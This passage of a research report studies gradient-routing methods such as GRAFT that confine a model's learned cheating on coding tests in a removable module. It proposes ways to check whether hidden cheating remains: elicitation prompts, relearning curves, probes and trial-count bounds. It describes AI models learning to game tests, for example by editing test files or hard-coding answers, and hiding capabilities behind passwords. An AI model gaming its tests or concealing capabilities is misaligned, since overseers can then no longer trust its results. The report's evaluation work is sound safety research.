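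The vector could also reduce an existing trait. Grant and colleagues continued training an already malicious model on malicious answers. The steering vector lowered the model's final evil score by 61 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the same training without protection. Inoculation prompts lowered it by only 0.7 points, although single fixed prompts did somewhat better in other tests. In the original model, inoculation prompts brought the gradient along the evil direction close to zero without reversing it, so they seem mostly to prevent new learning. The gradient along this direction only partly explains how the steering method works, since removing it weakened the method's effect but did not eliminate it.

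GRAFT's module is learned, not a fixed vector, so the same thing did not necessarily happen there. But it could have, because more than half of the unlabelled records were honest, and honest examples push r down in the toy model. Measuring the ablated model's internal signals along a direction for cheating, as Grant and colleagues did for evil, would help settle the question. Signals below the original model's level would suggest an added aversion to cheating.

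Another possible explanation is that GRAFT's model learned to ignore unusual instructions altogether, not just those about cheating. The prompt also told it to stop and report if it found no way past the tests, but it attempted an honest solution every time. A simple check would be to give the model an equally unusual but harmless instruction.

A developer might welcome an aversion to cheating, but it is weaker evidence of confinement than a return to the original rate of cheating. The aversion could be masking cheating that the kept adapter has also learned, and later training might gradually remove the aversion.

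Suppressing an unwanted trait doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a mathematical test, models trained with inoculation prompting rarely corrected a user's false claim, which they would need to do for their sycophancy to be cured. GRAFT's model, by contrast, solved tasks honestly.

### A frozen module or one learned during training

Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT's removable module as an inoculation adapter "learned online", meaning during the main training. For comparison, they trained an adapter on the labelled cheating records, froze it, and then trained the kept adapter on the rest. GRAFT did better, which they take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain their results.

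The toy model predicts the opposite. With a fifth of the cheating labelled and GRAFT's corrections in place, training both parts together leaves 0.4 of the behaviour in the kept parameters, while a frozen module that fully learned the behaviour beforehand leaves none. The frozen module would do worse only if less than 60% of what it learned from labelled cheats carried over to unlabelled ones, or if the jointly trained module benefited from something the toy model omits, such as absorption.

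Poor carry-over is plausible because the frozen adapter saw only a tenth of the records. GRAFT's module also learned from the unlabelled cheating, which was four times as plentiful as the labelled cheating, so it may just have become better at predicting the cheats in those records. Training a frozen adapter on all of the cheating records would show how much of GRAFT's lead comes from this extra data. Without that comparison, the lead is only weak evidence for absorption.

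A frozen module can also go out of date. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model at five times the learning rate they had used to prepare the security vector, the model became more harmful, though still much less so than without the vector. Preparing a new vector at the higher rate restored the protection. They suspect the original vector no longer suited weights that had changed so much. A module that keeps training can adapt to such changes.

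In return, freezing an inoculation adapter protects useful skills. The frozen adapter cannot learn from the honest examples in the task data, so discarding it does not remove skills those examples taught, whereas ablating GRAFT's module can remove them. The frozen adapter also needs no labels on the task data, provided the developer can find or write separate examples of the trait. Riché and colleagues found that examples from an unrelated dataset worked about as well as ones matched to the task. The frozen adapter is therefore convenient for a trait that a developer can describe in advance, but a developer cannot prepare one for a way of cheating that first appears during training.

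## How to measure what remains after removal

If an ablated model never cheats in a test, its remaining parameters may never have learned to cheat. They may instead have learned to cheat but need signals from the deleted module to do it, or the model may be too damaged to do much of anything. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model with others and using several kinds of test.

### Reference models

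| Reference model | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the unwanted examples | Everything left after ablation is leakage |
| Trained normally on all the data | Ablation removed a behaviour that the data would hardly have taught anyway |
| Same module without routing, then ablated | Routing caused a drop that really comes from deleting parameters |
| Matched to the routed model's general performance | General damage is successful removal |

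A model trained without the unwanted examples shows what the wanted data teaches by itself. Such a model is hard to get in practice, because a developer who could label every unwanted example would have little need for routing. Researchers avoid this problem by using data whose true labels they know. A developer could do something similar by planting a harmless stand-in for the behaviour in the real training data and hiding some of its labels from the routing method.

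Training the same model normally shows whether there was any undesired behaviour to confine. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the arithmetic game, and only two learned to cheat. If a routed version of one of the other six did not cheat after ablation, that would not be evidence that routing works.

Comparing the routed module with one trained without routing separates the effect of the masks from the effect of deletion. Ward and colleagues made this comparison in their 32-billion-parameter experiment.

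Differences in general performance can make one method's removal look more durable than another's. In the forest experiment by Cloud and colleagues, with every forest story labelled, they retrained each model on 64 of these stories. The routed model still had a higher forest loss than a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, but the two methods came out about equal after correcting for the routed model's worse general performance. To control for general performance, Shilov and colleagues used an earlier copy of the filtered model, which is an imperfect match because an undertrained model may relearn differently from a damaged one.

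### Asking for the behaviour

The rate of the behaviour on ordinary prompts is the best guide to what most users will encounter, but it does not capture behaviour that needs a cue. For example, Ward and colleagues' unrouted model cheated often only when told to.

Prompts that invite the behaviour reveal more of the behaviour that remains. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that simple changes to the questions could raise accuracy on the removed subject more than tenfold. Sometimes it was enough to rephrase a question or put five worked examples before it.

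In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show a capability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without one. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, prompts with examples and prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it) worked fairly well, and adding steering vectors to the model's internal signals was not effective.

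Failing to elicit a behaviour with prompts doesn't prove that it was removed, because another prompt might succeed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that RMU withstood many automated attacks but not some written by hand. A prompt with detailed examples of cheating may also teach a model to cheat, so the model that never trained on the behaviour should get the same prompts for comparison. Prompt-based tests also include tests for hidden triggers, such as prompts that resemble the training context.

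### Asking in several formats

Testing whether even a simple fact remains after removal takes more than one kind of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model can store the same fact in partly different parameters for different kinds of question.

They first tracked 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model knew a fact in one format but not in another format it could already handle. If every format drew on the same stored fact, we would expect the model to know it in both.

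They then searched finished models for a small set of neurons and attention heads behind each combination of fact and format. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off a set reduced accuracy in its own format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. The search favoured sets that had little effect on the other formats, so the result shows that such sets exist, but not that they are the only place where the model stores the fact.

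Reasoning step by step let the model recover much of the ability that the researchers had switched off. In a test on the locations of landmarks, switching off the set of parameters for a question's own format reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first.

For routing, this raises the possibility that the module learns a fact from prose in flagged articles while the kept parameters learn it from unflagged quiz questions. Nobody has tested this, but it is easy to check by questioning the ablated model in several formats, with and without reasoning.

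Multiple-choice tests alone could overstate or understate what remains. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that picking an answer takes less knowledge of a fact than producing one, so multiple choice may detect traces that the model could not turn into useful text. But a model might also fail at multiple choice and still answer an open question. Elhelo and colleagues studied only facts, but cheating also takes several forms. A model could edit a test file, hard-code an answer or explain to a user how to do either.

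### Relearning without teaching the answers

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that prompts miss, but enough fine-tuning will teach the behaviour to any model. Deeb and Roger object to counting the steps a model needs to relearn, because there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge. A removal method can also slow fine-tuning while leaving the knowledge in place.

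Their solution is to collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, have the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on some and test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event does not teach a model the year of another, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold years. The biography test by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, follows the same logic.

Deeb and Roger measured

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

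with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of retraining. They applied three unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had not done much harm elsewhere. Most of the knowledge had only been hard to reach.

The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored as much as 31.2% after retraining, perhaps because the researchers tried many training settings and kept the best result. If the original model scored nearly 100%, a model with no knowledge would therefore still have a recovery rate of about 25–31%, which is a better target than zero.

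Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on birthdays learned by fine-tuning, so they may have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to reverse. A method that works well on a behaviour added in a short fine-tuning stage may therefore work less well on one learned during pretraining.

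Researchers also checked that the retraining test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model people's birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the upper half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining it on other birthdays soon brought it back to 83%. The test might still fail if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model.

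### How large a relearning test should be

Few capabilities divide neatly into independent facts. Deeb and Roger cite coding as one that doesn't. For such capabilities, evaluators must rely partly on the size of the relearning test to tell whether it revealed a capability the model still had or taught it again.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how few parameters have to change to bring out what a model can already do. Training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. *Bits That Count* (2026) measures the generalisable information a model picks up during training. When the capability already exists, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of a model's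 best performance.

Training only a few parameters is an informative test because they can store little new information. A parameter stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, so 100 of them can carry at most 1,600 bits. The answers to 10,000 unrelated four-choice questions need 20,000 bits. If a model could answer them all after training only 100 parameters, it must have contained most of the answers beforehand.

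The same argument is much weaker for cheating. "Make the test always pass" is a short instruction, and a model with ordinary programming skills could learn it from a few examples even if its kept parameters had never learned to cheat. So fast relearning of a tendency is evidence of leakage only if a model never trained on it learns it more slowly.

These results suggest some rules for a relearning test:

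- Train on some facts, tasks or kinds of cheat and test on others.
- Run the same test on every reference model, and choose the best learning rate for each model separately. With a wide enough search, Deeb and Roger fully recovered knowledge from a model that its makers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.
- Start with a budget too small to teach much, such as one example or 100 trainable parameters. Increase it about tenfold at a time and report the whole curve.
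- Stop once the model that never saw the behaviour has learned it as well. Beyond that point, the test cannot tell the models apart.
- Set the largest budget in proportion to the unwanted data in the original training run, instead of fixing it at one size for every model, as Roland and colleagues did.

The relearning tests by Cloud and colleagues used 64 stories in one experiment and two documents in another, which puts them at the small end of this range. They can detect knowledge that is barely hidden, but they are a poor measure of what a determined attacker could restore.

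Equivalent exposure, which Shilov and colleagues used to express leakage as a number of training tokens, can be measured without training the ablated model to relearn what was removed. However, it misses knowledge that the model still has but cannot use, and it counts general damage to the model as removal.

A similar measure could work for cheating in supervised fine-tuning. A developer could train reference models on records with 0%, 1%, 3% and 10% cheating and find the one whose cheating rate matches the ablated model's. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed scale, because the model's own behaviour determines how many cheats it trains on.

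### Decoders, probes and gradients

Another approach is to look for the unwanted information inside the network. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues did this with two extra decoders, which they called certificates. They trained each one to reconstruct every digit from only one half of the 32-number encoding, without letting this training change the encoding.

The certificate for the 5–9 half could not reconstruct digits 0–4, although the main decoder, which used the whole encoding, could. If the main decoder can reconstruct a digit and a certificate cannot, the certificate's half probably lacks most of the information about that digit. This evidence is fairly strong because the certificate has no other source of information about the image, but a better decoder might find information the certificate missed.

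Language models are harder to test with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. A probe can detect that a text is about viruses because the text contains the word "virus", which does not show that the model knows any virology. Béna and Goodman had a similar problem when they got high accuracy from a random, untrained network. To show that knowledge remains, probes on the kept parameters' signals need to be more accurate than the same probes on a model that never trained on the subject.

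Probes can also miss knowledge that remains in the weights, because they read only the activations that a particular input produces, and that input may not trigger the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the information.

Measuring gradients during training shows where new learning is going, so it could reveal leakage before anyone ablates the model. Gradient size alone is a poor measure because large updates can cancel out. Even size and direction together, taken at one moment, don't show what the kept parameters have already learned. How far the weights moved is also a poor measure, because a small change may be enough to produce the behaviour and a large one may be unrelated to it.

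### A model with known storage locations

All of these measures would be easier to judge on a model whose developer knew where the information was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models to test unlearning methods. They continued training one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers.

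They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, normalisation layers and last two layers. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. This is gradient routing with complete labels, although the assigned weights are scattered through the network rather than forming a separate module. Unlearning methods then had to remove knowledge about the people in three of the groups and preserve knowledge about those in the other three.

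Boglioni and colleagues scored how precisely each method found the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight picked at random from the groups for removal shows stronger signs of editing than one picked at random from elsewhere. It would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect precision.

On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, removed the information almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to edit. Testing only the models' answers would have shown little difference between the two methods, but SimNPO scored 0.515 for precision and the oracle scored 0.915.

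The researchers then tried to bring the removed details back. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about other people whose details the models had memorised, then prompted them 200 times about each of 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone and licence numbers it was no more resistant than SimNPO. The oracle and SimNPO used different training objectives, so the experiment does not prove that precision made the removal last.

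These models do not show that routing confines knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues know which weights the text about each person could change directly, but ordinary text kept training all the other weights alongside them, and those could have adapted. The models would still be useful for testing routing in several ways:

- Researchers could reset one group's weights to their values from before this training and check whether the details disappear. This would be closer to ablation than the oracle's method, which edits the weights by further training.
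- They could withhold the group label from some of the text about each person and measure how much the model learned outside the assigned weights.
- They could deliberately let 1% or 10% of the details update all the weights, then run the usual tests. If a relearning test cannot find a leak of 10%, a clean result from it would be no reason to rule out a leak of 1%.

The last of these seems the most valuable, because researchers have no good estimate of the smallest leak their tests can detect. But it would calibrate those tests only for separate facts. Doing the same for cheating would require a model with a known amount of cheating planted in its kept parameters.

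### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model cheats with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no cheating in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model never cheats in 99 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its cheating rate is 3.0%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without cheating. A model with a cheating rate of 0.1% would still cheat on about 1,000 out of a million tasks.

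Repeating the same tasks is not a full substitute for new ones. If a model attempts each of 99 tasks 30 times, it makes 2,970 attempts, but attempts at the same task tend to go the same way. A common approximation is

effective trials = attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,970 attempts are worth only about 760 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%. If the model always behaves the same way on a given task, they are worth 99.

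The judge's errors also affect the measurement. If the judge catches only 80% of cheats, a bound of 3.0% on detected cheating becomes 3.7% for all cheating. When cheating is very rare, false alarms are the bigger problem. If a model cheats on 0.1% of tasks and the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, about nine in ten flagged attempts will be honest, so a person should read them.

None of these calculations covers the chance that another training run would turn out differently. If eight runs with different random seeds all succeed, the same formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the share of runs that would fail. The bound is 63% for three successful runs and 95% for one. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 successful runs, which would be too expensive with a large model. A realistic plan is to use many seeds on small models and at least a few at the target size.

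Three thousand clean results on one kind of cheat are no evidence about another, so evaluators should report separate rates for kinds that the monitor catches, kinds that it misses and at least one kind that never appeared in training.

Results can also change after release if the developer keeps training the model. Doshi and Stickland found that training on *unrelated* data could almost completely restore performance that unlearning had suppressed. Their models had learned the subject normally and then unlearned it, so routed models may be more stable. Developers still have good reason to repeat the tests after any later training, including training that looks harmless.

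### A proposed test protocol

The following protocol is this report's proposal. The order matters, because a failure at an early step makes later results hard to interpret.

1. Before training, define the behaviour, list its known forms and decide what rate would be acceptable. Keep at least one form out of training.
2. Train the routed model and the reference models, with several seeds for each.
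3. Test the full model with the module on. If it does not show the behaviour, there is nothing to confine.
4. Ablate the module and measure performance on the wanted task. If the release plan includes a repair stage, run the remaining tests both before and after it.
5. Measure the rate of the behaviour on ordinary prompts, then on prompts that invite it. Vary the format, include possible triggers and use enough separate tasks for the chosen bound.
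6. Run the relearning test on every model and compare the curves.
7. Train the ablated model on ordinary, harmless data and repeat steps 5 and 6.
8. Use probes, gradients and weight measurements to investigate surprises, but not as a substitute for the earlier steps.

GRAFT's result on recorded coding work is a useful case to try this on because Ward and colleagues included unusually good reference models.

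| Part of the protocol | In the published comparison | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | Untrained, perfectly filtered, normally trained and unrouted models | More than one seed for each |
| Full model | Only the ablated version | The cheating rate with the module on |
| Wanted task | About as many honest solutions as perfect filtering when told to cheat | A reference matched to the lower honest performance on ordinary prompts |
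| Prompts | 99 tasks, with and without one long prompt | Other invitations, and about 3,000 tasks for a bound of 0.1% |
| Judge | A small language model, plus some reading by hand | An estimate of how many cheats the judge misses |
| Forms of cheating | Labels chosen at random | Kinds of cheat that the labels always miss |
| Relearning | None | Curves for the routed and reference models |
| Later training | None | The same tests after harmless training |

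The relearning curves would probably add the most information. A researcher could fine-tune the routed, filtered and untrained models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cheating records, then test them on different tasks and different kinds of cheating. Before this fine-tuning, the routed model cheats 0% of the time when told to, and the filtered model about 30%. If the routed model overtook the filtered one after a little training, its kept adapter had probably learned to cheat and something was suppressing it. If it stayed level with or below the filtered model until both had learned to cheat, a hidden ability to cheat would be much less likely, though an aversion to cheating could still be slowing relearning.
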